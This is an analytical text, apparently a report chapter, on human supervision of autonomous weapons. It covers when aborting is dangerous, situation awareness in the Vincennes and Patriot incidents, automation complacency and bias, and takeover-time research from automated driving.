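The operator must also know what the weapon will do after an abort. A drone might circle, fly home or crash where it is, depending on its design, and a crash above a village could harm people.

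An operator who takes manual control, by contrast, needs nearly all the information in the table, including some that the machine had been handling without human attention.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

An abort requires so little knowledge that an operator can order one whenever unsure. This is a workable rule for many offensive weapons. If an operator mistakenly stops a drone that is searching for a tank, the usual result is a missed target. The rule is dangerous for defensive weapons, because if an operator stops a ship's last working gun as a missile approaches, the missile hits the ship.

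The US Navy has made both mistakes. Liebhaber and Feher pair the *Vincennes*, which identified a harmless airliner as a threat in 1988, with the frigate USS *Stark*, which failed to identify a real threat. An Iraqi jet attacked the *Stark* in 1987, and its missiles killed 37 of the crew. A rule of stopping when in doubt might have saved the airliner, but it would not have protected the *Stark*.

How strong the doubt has to be depends on how many people could die either way. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real attack, *M* the number of people the attack would kill, and *F* the number the weapon would kill if the track were friendly or civilian. Assume that the weapon always hits and that nothing else can stop the attack. On average, *pM* people then die if the operator stops the weapon, and (1 − *p*)*F* die if the operator lets it fire. Stopping it results in fewer deaths on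 average only if *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose the attack would kill 30 sailors. If the track might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, stopping the weapon saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack is below 2/32, or about 6%. If the track might be an airliner carrying 290 people, that threshold rises to 290/320, or about 91%. The same evidence could therefore justify opposite decisions in the two cases.

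Other defences change the result too. If a second weapon would stop nine out of ten such attacks, the expected loss from holding fire drops from 30 sailors to three, and the threshold for the friendly jet rises from 6% to 40%. An operator who does not know about the second weapon may therefore fire when holding fire would be better.

The calculation counts only lives, and leaves out the law and the effect on pilots who learn that their own side may shoot at them. No one could do it during an attack, but commanders can do it beforehand and tell the operator how much doubt is enough to justify intervening.

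### Working through a hostile track

Consider a frigate in a narrow sea crossed by airline routes. Its air-defence system is in automatic mode and will fire at any track it rates as hostile that comes within 20 kilometres, unless the operator vetoes the engagement. An unidentified track appears 50 kilometres away, closing at 200 metres per second. It gives no IFF reply, and the system rates it as hostile. The operator has 150 seconds before the system fires.

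| SA level | Fact the operator needs | Can the machine supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Position, speed, course and altitude | Yes |
| 1. Perception | Whether the aircraft answers the IFF query | Yes |
| 1. Perception | Radar emissions from the aircraft | Yes, with a suitable receiver |
| 1. Perception | Where the aircraft took off | Partly, if radar covered the place |
| 1. Perception | The weapon's mode and firing line | Yes |
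| 1. Perception | Today's flights, intelligence and orders | Only if someone has entered them |
| 2. Comprehension | Why the system rates the track as hostile | Yes, if its makers built it to list the evidence |
| 2. Comprehension | Whether the IFF equipment works | Partly, because some faults go undetected |
| 2. Comprehension | Whether the flight path fits an airliner or an attack | Partly |
| 2. Comprehension | An innocent reason for odd behaviour, such as a delay or damage | No, unless someone reports it |
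| 3. Projection | When the weapon will fire | Yes |
| 3. Projection | When the aircraft could attack | Partly, since this depends on what it is |
| 3. Projection | What will happen after a veto | Partly, since other ships may act |
| 3. Projection | Whether a radio call could settle the matter in time | No |

The machine can supply most of the perception in this example, but comprehension depends much more on other people. The operator still cannot leave level 1 to the machine, because they need the raw readings to check the label. Liebhaber and Feher report that naval officers interviewed for the TADMUS programme asked for raw data for this reason.

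An operator must first know whether a "hostile" label rests on evidence of an attack or only on the lack of evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Aboard the *Vincennes*, a crewman wrongly reported detecting a military identification signal from an Iranian airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the airliner would still have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" without the crewman's report. Such a label gives the operator no evidence beyond the missing reply that produced it.

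Suppose the frigate's operator sees that the track is climbing and is a few kilometres from the centre of an airline route. It came from an airfield that airliners and fighters share, so its origin is weak evidence either way. A colleague then reports that an airliner left that airfield 20 minutes late. Together, the climb and the late departure give the operator credible reason to doubt that the aircraft is hostile, though they don't prove it is civilian. The operator can veto this engagement and ask for a radio call, while leaving the system free to engage other tracks. To hold all fire, the operator would also need to be confident that no real attack was coming from elsewhere.

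After a veto, the ship is still at risk if the aircraft is an attacker, because it may be able to launch a missile from more than 20 kilometres away. The system's firing line is therefore only the deadline for stopping the shot. The operator must judge separately how long the ship can safely wait.

People can have all these facts and still combine them badly. In the studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarise, experienced personnel formed an early idea of what kind of aircraft they were seeing, judged later evidence against it, and showed no sign of switching to another idea when the evidence conflicted. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, they explained the data in a way that fit their first idea. Morrison and colleagues report that Navy teams in simulations kept their initial threat assessment regardless of new information. The two findings come from related Navy research, so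 they are not fully independent. Neither shows how people react when a machine supplies the first idea, but an operator who starts from "hostile" could plausibly explain away the climb in the same way.

### Knowledge spread across a crew

On a real frigate, different people would be the first to learn different facts in the table. One operator watches the radar, another listens for emissions, a third talks to aircraft, and an officer holds the veto. Team SA means that each of them has the awareness their own job requires. The crew in the earlier missile-battery example could lack this. The National Academies distinguish team SA from shared SA, which covers only the facts that several members need, such as the weapon's mode and which track they are discussing.

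Team SA failed in 1988 between USS *Sides* and USS *Vincennes*, which were tracking the same aircraft. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, saw a gradual climb and no emissions typical of an F-14 fighter, and judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed its more advanced Aegis radar gave it a better picture. The assumption was reasonable, but it kept a correct judgement from the captain who was deciding whether to fire.

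On the *Vincennes* itself, an accurate report about the wrong aircraft misled the captain, Will Rogers. He asked about the approaching aircraft by its track number, 4474, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had merged the airliner's track with track 4131 from the *Sides* and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. The jet was descending at that speed, while the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots. Puscas, as noted earlier, blames an overcomplicated display for the false impression of a descent. Both explanations can be true if the display did not make the change of number obvious.

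The mix-up may not have decided the outcome. According to Crowe, the report of a descent came after Rogers had permission to fire, only 20 to 30 seconds before the launch. Still, a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have given Rogers a last reason to doubt that it was attacking.

Such errors can occur without an unusual computer fault. In the simulations that Morrison and colleagues describe, experienced teams confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. The Navy began this research because of the *Vincennes*, so the researchers were presumably alert to such mistakes. The simulations don't measure how often they occur at sea.

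Air traffic control has better figures, though for a different job. A 1993 study of controllers' operational errors by Rodgers and Nye, cited by Endsley and Rodgers, found communications errors in 36% of cases and problems involving the radar display in 57%. Controllers often made errors even with the right data on the screen. They used displayed information inappropriately in 47% of cases and misidentified information in 14%, with some cases in both groups.

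Crews can also lose knowledge when one person replaces another. Endsley and Rodgers describe a near-collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. A controller had noticed the possible conflict but became preoccupied with other tasks, and neither followed it up nor told the relief controller. One pilot avoided the collision at the last moment with a manoeuvre that injured 24 people. Similarly, the new watch on the *Gettysburg* took over without knowing about the IFF faults.

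Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that shared awareness requires more than shared information, because people and machines may interpret the same information differently. Their argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment, but it could plausibly apply on the frigate. A technician may take "unknown" to mean only that no reply has arrived, while an officer who expects an attack may hear it as a warning.

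The officer with the veto therefore also needs to know which crew member would have heard about a late flight or a faulty receiver, and should ask that person directly. When asking about a track, the officer should give its position as well as its number, so that a colleague looking at a different aircraft has a chance to notice the mismatch.

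## Why supervising automation erodes awareness

An operator can begin a watch well informed and lose much of that knowledge within hours without making any obvious mistake, because the weapon does the work and watching it is a poor way to stay informed. This is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. It has several causes, which damage different levels of situation awareness and call for different remedies.

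### How awareness declines

Vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention while waiting for something rare, declines during a long watch. People find it hard to concentrate on a display where almost nothing happens, and much of an air-defence watch is like that. Lapses in attention reduce awareness at level 1, because the operator may not notice a new track or a change of mode. The decline has little to do with trust, since even an operator who distrusts the weapon will tire of watching a quiet display.

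Operators become complacent after a machine has worked reliably for a long time. They check it less because their checks have never found a problem. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, places this loss of awareness at level 1 too, because people look less at the process the automation is handling and so miss the failure. Operators can remain complacent even if a rest break restores their vigilance.

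Complacency is hard to avoid because an individual operator may never see the machine fail. If a weapon mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator supervises 200 tracks a year, the operator has about an 82% chance of encountering no errors that year. Wickens calls such a failure a "black swan", an event so rare that users do not expect it to happen to them.

Driving offers an example, though drivers have neither a crew nor military training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot in 2016 and admitted to missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. McNeill presumably understood the product better than most customers, so ignorance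 of its limits can't fully explain such inattention.

Asking operators how much they trust a weapon would not reveal how complacent they are. Wickens distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and notes that they often correlate only weakly. People who distrust automation still rely on it when they are overloaded or ordered to use it. A sceptical crew ordered to stay in automatic mode may therefore check no more than a trusting one.

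Passive processing mainly impairs comprehension, level 2 of situation awareness. To classify an aircraft by hand, an operator must compare its altitude, course and emissions and work out what they mean together. An operator who reads the label "hostile" can skip that work. Psychologists have found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves, and the same probably applies to judgements about tracks. The supervising operator may have seen every relevant number and still not know why the track is suspicious.

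Poor feedback deprives operators of cues they used to get from doing the work. If a tracking system fills gaps in the radar returns with predicted positions, its display shows a smooth line. An operator plotting by hand would notice the gaps and start to doubt the radar. Losing this evidence damages level 1. Poor feedback also obscures what the machine is doing. Wickens places this problem at level 2 and observes that people then intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. Level 3 suffers too, because operators cannot project the behaviour of a machine whose current state they have misunderstood. The Patriot director who readied the launchers in 2003 seems to have made this error.

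The last cause is automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues divide into two kinds of error. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator misses an approaching missile because no alarm sounded. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction or recommendation, as when an operator lets the weapon fire at a friendly jet because the screen identifies it as a missile.

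Wickens assigns automation bias to level 1 (perception), on the grounds that people follow the machine without looking at the data behind its advice. That seems too narrow, because Kahn and colleagues describe severe cases in which people side with the machine despite contradictory evidence. Those people have perceived the evidence, so their failure is at level 2 (comprehension).

Time pressure makes the bias worse, but the bias also occurs without it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People had far longer to reconsider than any weapon crew would, yet they accepted the system's figures, even though that meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

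### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines would not make these problems go away. Her argument starts with designers, who automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that they may have given little thought to supporting. The operator is usually left to monitor the automation and, if it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

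Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it both require more skill than they appear to. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains, an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless when they had to take over. The first irony is therefore that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. On a warship, an operator must know the right label to recognise a wrong one, and the automation was supposed to replace that skill.

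Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes a related irony, that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. The easy parts keep a person informed. An operator who has classified 50 ordinary airliners knows what that evening's traffic looks like, so an odd 51st track stands out. If the machine classifies the first 50, the operator has to judge the odd one without that background, and perhaps with rusty skills.

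Bainbridge's argument is reasoning about industrial control, so it cannot establish how large these effects are. It also fits weapons imperfectly. The operator of an industrial process may have time to call for help, while a weapon crew usually has much less, which if anything makes the argument more worrying for weapons.

Endsley extended it in 2017 with what she calls the automation conundrum. The more capable and reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. It does not follow that better automation is more dangerous.

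Suppose a weapon mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100 and its operator catches 90% of the errors, leaving one aircraft in 1,000 in danger. A new version mislabels only one in 1,000, but its operator has grown complacent and catches 20% of the errors, leaving one in 1,250 in danger. The weapon's error rate has fallen by nine tenths, but the risk to friendly aircraft has fallen by only a fifth. A planner who assumed that the operator would still catch 90% of the errors would have expected one aircraft in 10,000 to be in danger.

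The new arrangement is worse once conditions change. If jamming raises the error rate of either version to one in 20, the attentive operator misses the error on one friendly aircraft in 200, and the complacent operator misses it on one in 25. These numbers are invented to illustrate how reliable automation can improve safety within its design limits and reduce it outside them.

### What the experiments measured

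Endsley and Kiris tested the link between awareness and recovery in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice or make choices. The experimenters varied how much control the participants kept, and then the expert system failed. Participants with low SA took longer to decide after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation preserved SA and the ability to resume the task better than full automation did.

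Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost SA. A laboratory session is probably too short for much boredom or complacency to develop, so the experiment is stronger evidence for passive processing than against those other causes. Low SA was also associated with slower decisions, and for a weapon crew with a minute to act, a slow decision may be almost as bad as a wrong one.

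Later researchers asked whether the loss grows steadily as machines take over more of a task. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two "degrees of automation".

A machine's degree of automation depends on which stages of a task it handles and how much it does at each stage. The four stages are gathering information (such as picking out objects on radar), analysing it (such as labelling an object as a missile), choosing what to do, and doing it. At the third stage, a machine might list several options, recommend one, act unless a human vetoes the choice, or act with no human involved.

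The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (every increase in automation went with a worse result) to +1 (every increase went with a better one).

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
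| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The averages combine mixed results. SA fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Endsley herself ran one of those two with David Kaber, testing 30 people on a range of automation levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automation can raise SA by freeing people to take in more of the situation. In later experiments, this benefit tended to disappear when participants had other tasks to attend to, as weapon crews usually do.

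The correlations also don't show how large the losses were. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant. A one-second delay could therefore count the same as a one-minute delay.

### Where the losses grow

The losses seem to grow most between the second and third stages, when the machine begins to choose the action as well as analyse the situation. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance while the automation worked rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90, close to the minimum of −1.

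An autonomous weapon is by definition beyond this boundary, since it selects and engages targets itself. Giving the operator a veto does not change this, because an operator who only vetoes does not have to choose each action. A system that labels tracks and leaves every engagement to a human stays on the safer side. So the finding would be important for weapons if it were well established.

The result is less secure than −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and a co-author on the meta-analysis had worked on both, and one of these experiments found no loss of situation awareness. The explanation is still plausible, because choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation. But two experiments cannot establish where the danger begins, and the result needs independent confirmation.

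In an experiment on weapon release, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual operation with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Both kinds of automation reduced tracking errors compared with manual operation, so pilots who kept the release decision still got some of the benefits of automation.

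The task is much closer to a weapon crew's work than the 1995 navigation task was. Quick responses on a monitoring task show that a pilot is paying attention, but an operator needs more than attention to recognise a wrongly identified target. A pilot who keeps the release decision may still accept the computer's identification without checking it.

### Trained crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether professionals show the same pattern. Eight licensed crews of three ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, using a computerised system for carrying out procedures at four degrees of automation.

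Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief valves, during which one valve stuck open. Another disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the stuck valve a problem again. The crews had to work out that they could stop the loss of coolant by closing a second valve.

More automation did not make crews significantly worse at handling the stuck valve, and their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be wary of applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They had a theoretical reason to expect this result, having argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, so laboratory data are a poor basis for predicting performance in them.

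Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected first that the automation never failed, because the fault was in the valve. A system that keeps working and helps crews manage faults might well improve their performance. This is a fair point about the lumberjack effect as they define it, but it matters less for weapons. When a friendly jet with a dead transponder matches the profile of a missile, the fault also lies outside the weapon's software, and the operator still has to notice it.

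Their criticism of the SA measure is harder to answer. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. An air-defence officer may know that altitude matters and still believe that a climbing airliner is descending. Because the crews gave their ratings after the scenario, they may also have understood events by then that had puzzled them earlier. The reported rise in SA is therefore weak evidence that automation kept them aware during the emergency.

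The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, which supports the critics. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance did not decline, whereas Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more. Self-reports can be wrong, and crews might have complained about unfamiliar automation regardless of its effects. But experienced operators may also sense a loss of control that does not show up in performance data from only eight crews.

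Another objection was the small sample. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, which they calculated would give them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They again found no significant effect on response time or performance. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their response to the critique, they stood by their conclusions.

The finding about performance is therefore better supported than the finding about situation awareness, though one doubt remains. Every original scenario involved a stuck valve, so crews may have been expecting one after the first. The problem stayed difficult, and some crews never solved it, but it may not have surprised them. The experiment also did not measure performance when everything worked, so it could not have shown a trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance during faults.

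### How far the findings apply to weapon crews

Other experiments with trained or military participants are inconclusive. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) tested six US Air Force personnel on planning routes for drones and found that more automation made no significant difference to their situation awareness. But the participants were new to the task, and six people are too few to rule out even a large effect. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of possible collisions. They did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they appeared to do worse than without it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

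Accident records show that trained professionals lose awareness when they supervise automation. Endsley attributed 58% of a set of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents to this loss. The Patriot shootdowns, as Hawley describes them, fit the same pattern. However, accident records leave out the occasions when a supervising crew noticed a problem and corrected it, so they establish that loss of awareness occurs outside the laboratory but not how often.

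Laboratory experiments probably understate the danger for weapon crews. Experimenters usually include several failures in one session because they need data, and people often miss the first failure but get better at spotting later ones. A weapon operator may face only one serious failure in a career, after months of uneventful watches, and it may come during an attack. Experiments also seldom include an enemy trying to make the machine's mistakes look convincing.

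In other ways, the experiments may overstate the danger. Failures in most of them occur at random, so participants cannot learn when to be suspicious. An experienced crew may know that its radar struggles near a particular coastline or that labels become unreliable in heavy jamming, and can pay more attention then. Crew members may also catch what a colleague misses. Neither advantage guarantees that a crew will catch a failure, since the *Gettysburg* had a full crew and a logbook recording its IFF faults.

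A little experience can make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who know nothing about a technology may fear it, while those with slight familiarity can become overconfident. Armies that rotate operators to new jobs after a short time may therefore keep many of them at the overconfident stage. This is an inference from research on other technologies, not a measured fact about weapon crews.

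Jamieson and Skraaning's warning about transferring results between settings also applies to their own experiment. Nuclear crews follow detailed written procedures, and the first part of each scenario alone took about half an hour. An air-defence crew may have two minutes to decide whether a track is friendly. Results from nuclear operators may therefore not carry over to missile crews, just as results from students may not carry over to nuclear operators.

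Supervising autonomous weapons probably erodes operators' awareness, as supervising automation did in these experiments. The mechanisms are general, accidents show that they affect professionals, and the main counter-evidence relies on a weak measure of situation awareness. But the size of the loss probably differs, so commanders can't use the experimental figures to predict how many errors a particular crew will miss. They should expect some loss of awareness and measure it with that crew and that weapon.

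Having a human do more of the work can make an accident more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches, because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Their instructions are to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. This is far easier than watching overnight for an attack that may never come, because a launch is short and the pilot knows exactly when it will happen.

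Kahn and colleagues also warn against the opposite bias. They see the US Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the machine and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human, and find that either bias can cause harm. Wickens recommends less automation in safety-critical systems, particularly less automated decision making, but acknowledges that this gives up some of the benefits. If a human must choose each target, a drone that searches an area for an hour may miss a few opportunities, but a ship relying on a gun to stop a missile seconds away may be lost.

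## How long an intervention takes, and what to do when time is too short

An operator who has lost awareness can usually rebuild it, but that takes time, and an attack may be over first. An intervention can succeed only if this inequality holds:

*time to notice + time to rebuild SA + time to decide + time to act + time to transmit < time budget*

The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when an intervention can still change the outcome. The operator must first notice that something is wrong. An alarm may cut this to a second or two, but if the weapon cannot detect its own error, noticing may take longer than the whole budget. The operator must then rebuild situation awareness (SA) by perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. After that, the operator must choose an intervention, which in many crews includes getting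 permission, and enter the command. The delay before the command reaches the weapon is tiny for a gun on the operator's own ship but may be seconds for a distant drone.

The sum is approximate because an operator can save time by reaching for a switch while still reading the screen, or lose time by having to go back a step after an unexpected answer.

The deadline depends on the intervention. An operator can stop a shot until launch, or a little later if the missile can be aborted in flight. To order a shot that the weapon has failed to take, the operator must act well before the attacker arrives, because the interceptor needs time to reach it.

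### A missile 24 kilometres away

Suppose a ship's air-defence weapon mislabels an incoming missile as a friendly aircraft and does not engage it. The missile is 24 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 80 seconds. The interceptor needs 30 seconds to launch and destroy it, which leaves the crew 50 seconds to overrule the label and order the shot. The times in this table are assumptions for illustration only.

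| Step | Assumed time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the weapon is not engaging | 8 s | 42 s |
| Rebuild SA | 20 s | 22 s |
| Decide to fire | 7 s | 15 s |
| Enter the command | 4 s | 11 s |
| Transmit it | 1 s | 10 s |

The crew finishes with 10 seconds to spare. If a second unidentified track appears and takes 15 seconds to assess, the crew finishes 5 seconds late. This happens even if the track is harmless, because the crew has to assess it to find out.

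If there is only one track but the operator works ashore over a link that adds 2 seconds in each direction, the picture is 2 seconds old when it arrives and the command takes 2 extra seconds to reach the ship. The margin shrinks from 10 seconds to 6. Each time the operator requests another sensor reading, the round trip adds another 4 seconds, so two requests make the shot 2 seconds late.

The original figures also give a minimum warning distance. The crew needs 40 seconds and the interceptor needs 30, and the missile covers 21 kilometres in those 70 seconds. If the first sign of trouble comes when the missile is closer than that, this crew will be too late even if it makes no mistakes.

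Many crews can miss a deadline even when the average time is well within it. If crews' times were normally distributed with a mean of 40 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about one crew in six would miss the 50-second deadline. Planners should therefore test the inequality with a slow crew's times.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most published measurements of intervention time come from automated driving, not weapons. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it meets a situation it can't handle, such as a crash blocking the lane, and then sounds a takeover request. Researchers time how long the driver takes to respond.

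*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

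Much of that range reflects how urgently the drivers had to act. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. In experiments that compared short and long time budgets, drivers with the long budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first.

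Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over, so experiments that average repeated trials probably underestimate how long a weapon operator would take to respond to a first serious failure.

The averages have another bias in the same direction because, as Zhang and colleagues note, they leave out drivers who never responded. They warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, since accidents depend on the slowest responses, not the mean. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers risk nothing by being slow. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers.

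Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles also shows that drivers still need time after their first input. They divide the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer, which the driver uses to steer around the hazard and steady the car. In ten studies whose researchers had suggested a sufficient budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so a designer who allowed only for the takeover time would have left out more than two thirds of the budget.

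The time researchers suggested giving drivers to take over ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the drivers and the situation. More time is not always better, because drivers who get a request very early may see no danger and dismiss it as a false alarm. A weapon operator could react the same way to an alarm about a track that is still far away and ambiguous.

### How long it takes to grasp a scene

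Other research measures what people know after a given number of seconds. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's viewpoint. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed.

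Participants stopped getting better at counting the cars after about 7 seconds, and at placing them after about 12. They were still getting better at judging relative speed at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. This order makes sense because people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. Eye tracking was consistent with this explanation, as participants first divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, and later looked mostly at the road ahead.

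The 20-second figure may be too pessimistic for obvious dangers. The other cars' speeds differed from the participant's by at most 2.5 metres per second, which is hard to see, and a car braking sharply would stand out sooner. The test also relied on memory, and the researchers excluded two participants who had kept track of the cars on their fingers.

In other respects the task was easier than a real takeover. Participants were already watching when the clip began, with nothing else to do and no decision to make. They also did not have to work out which cars mattered, so the experiment mainly measured level 1 SA, plus the speed judgements needed for level 3. Comprehension would presumably take longer.

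People may feel ready before they are. In a pilot study for the same experiment, seven participants pressed a key when they felt able to take over safely, and generally found 12 seconds enough. But in the main experiment, speed judgements still improved significantly between 12 and 20 seconds. Participants who said they had had enough time were no more accurate than the others, although a modest link could easily go undetected in a group this small.

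People who have little time to take over also check fewer hazards. SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* describes a Dutch simulator study in which 50 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Drivers given four seconds' notice looked at 29% of the latent hazards (places where a danger might emerge), while those given six seconds looked at 47%.

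People miss more when they only have time for a quick look, especially when what they are looking for is subtle. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second. They detected 70% of obvious cancers but only 30% of subtle ones, compared with 98% and 74% with unlimited time. A weapon's most dangerous errors are likely to be subtle, since an absurd label would make almost any operator suspicious.

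### A fast reaction is not regained awareness

Together, these results show that drivers can act well before they understand the scene. The average driver in Zhang's analysis had braked or steered within three seconds, but after that much time Lu's participants could not yet reliably say how many cars were around them. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and a driver can brake correctly without counting the cars. Still, a quick response does not prove that the person has recovered SA. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) makes the same point, calling takeover time "only one stage of the transition".

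Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested the speed and quality of takeovers separately. They gave 57 drivers in a self-driving simulator a memory task and a takeover request seven seconds before a collision, after which the drivers had to change lanes. The researchers used statistical models to analyse 466 takeovers and see which information about the drivers best predicted their performance.

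Higher situation awareness (SA) was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, which is what a driver can manage minus what the situation demands. Someone may therefore understand the situation and still intervene badly because there is too much to do at once. However, each drive lasted only 30 to 60 seconds before the takeover request, so drivers had little time to disengage, and SA might matter more after a long period of monitoring. The models also show which factors predict good takeovers, but not which ones cause them.

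A weapon operator who aborts within three seconds of an alarm may have reacted to the noise without assessing the situation. This matters most when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a ship under attack.

In most of these experiments, drivers also received a prompt to take over. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied takeovers without one. They put 48 drivers in a simulated car that failed to detect hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board, and gave no alarm. Some drivers saw boxes on the windscreen around the objects that the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box revealed the failure. The analysis suggests that such displays improved takeovers by raising situation awareness, though the drivers rated their own awareness.

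That clue works because a driver can see the pedestrian through the windscreen, but a weapon operator often sees only what the sensors have found. If the radar misses an aircraft, it doesn't appear on the screen, so the operator can't notice that its label is missing. There is then no upper limit on how long the operator might take to notice the error.

### What carries over to weapons

Takeover times measured in cars do not transfer to weapons. A driver looks directly at the road, uses a skill practised for years and can usually make things safer by braking. A weapon operator reads displays and may have to ask someone else about a late flight or a faulty receiver. A single radio call could take longer than an average driver's whole takeover. But some steps may be faster, because an air-defence display shows a track's speed as a number, so the operator need not watch the track for 20 seconds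 to judge whether it is moving fast.

The pattern probably does carry over from driving to weapons, because it follows from general features of attention. People react before they understand, they grasp where things are before how those things are moving, and the slowest people take far longer than average. Hawley reaches a similar view from experience with Patriot. He reads General Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's "mad scramble" to rebuild its situation awareness, and doubts that drivers of self-driving cars will do any better.

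The *Gettysburg* incident shows that the later steps can also be slow. There were about 40 seconds to prevent the second launch, less than the crew had in the worked example, but the officer who could have overruled the cruiser gave no order for almost five minutes. Deciding and acting take a driver only a moment, but they can use up all the available time when several people share the job.

One way an enemy can make intervention harder is to shorten the time operators have to intervene, for example by flying a missile low so that the ship's radar detects it late. The ship cannot slow the missile to give its operators more time, whereas a self-driving car can slow down to give its driver more time.

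Deception also affects whether more time helps. Lu's participants generally became more accurate the longer they looked, because the motorway clips contained nothing false. If an enemy has fed the radar a convincing false track, watching the same display for longer may make the operator more confident but no more accurate. Extra time helps if the operator uses it to check a source the enemy has not corrupted, so the estimate for rebuilding SA should include the time needed to reach that source.

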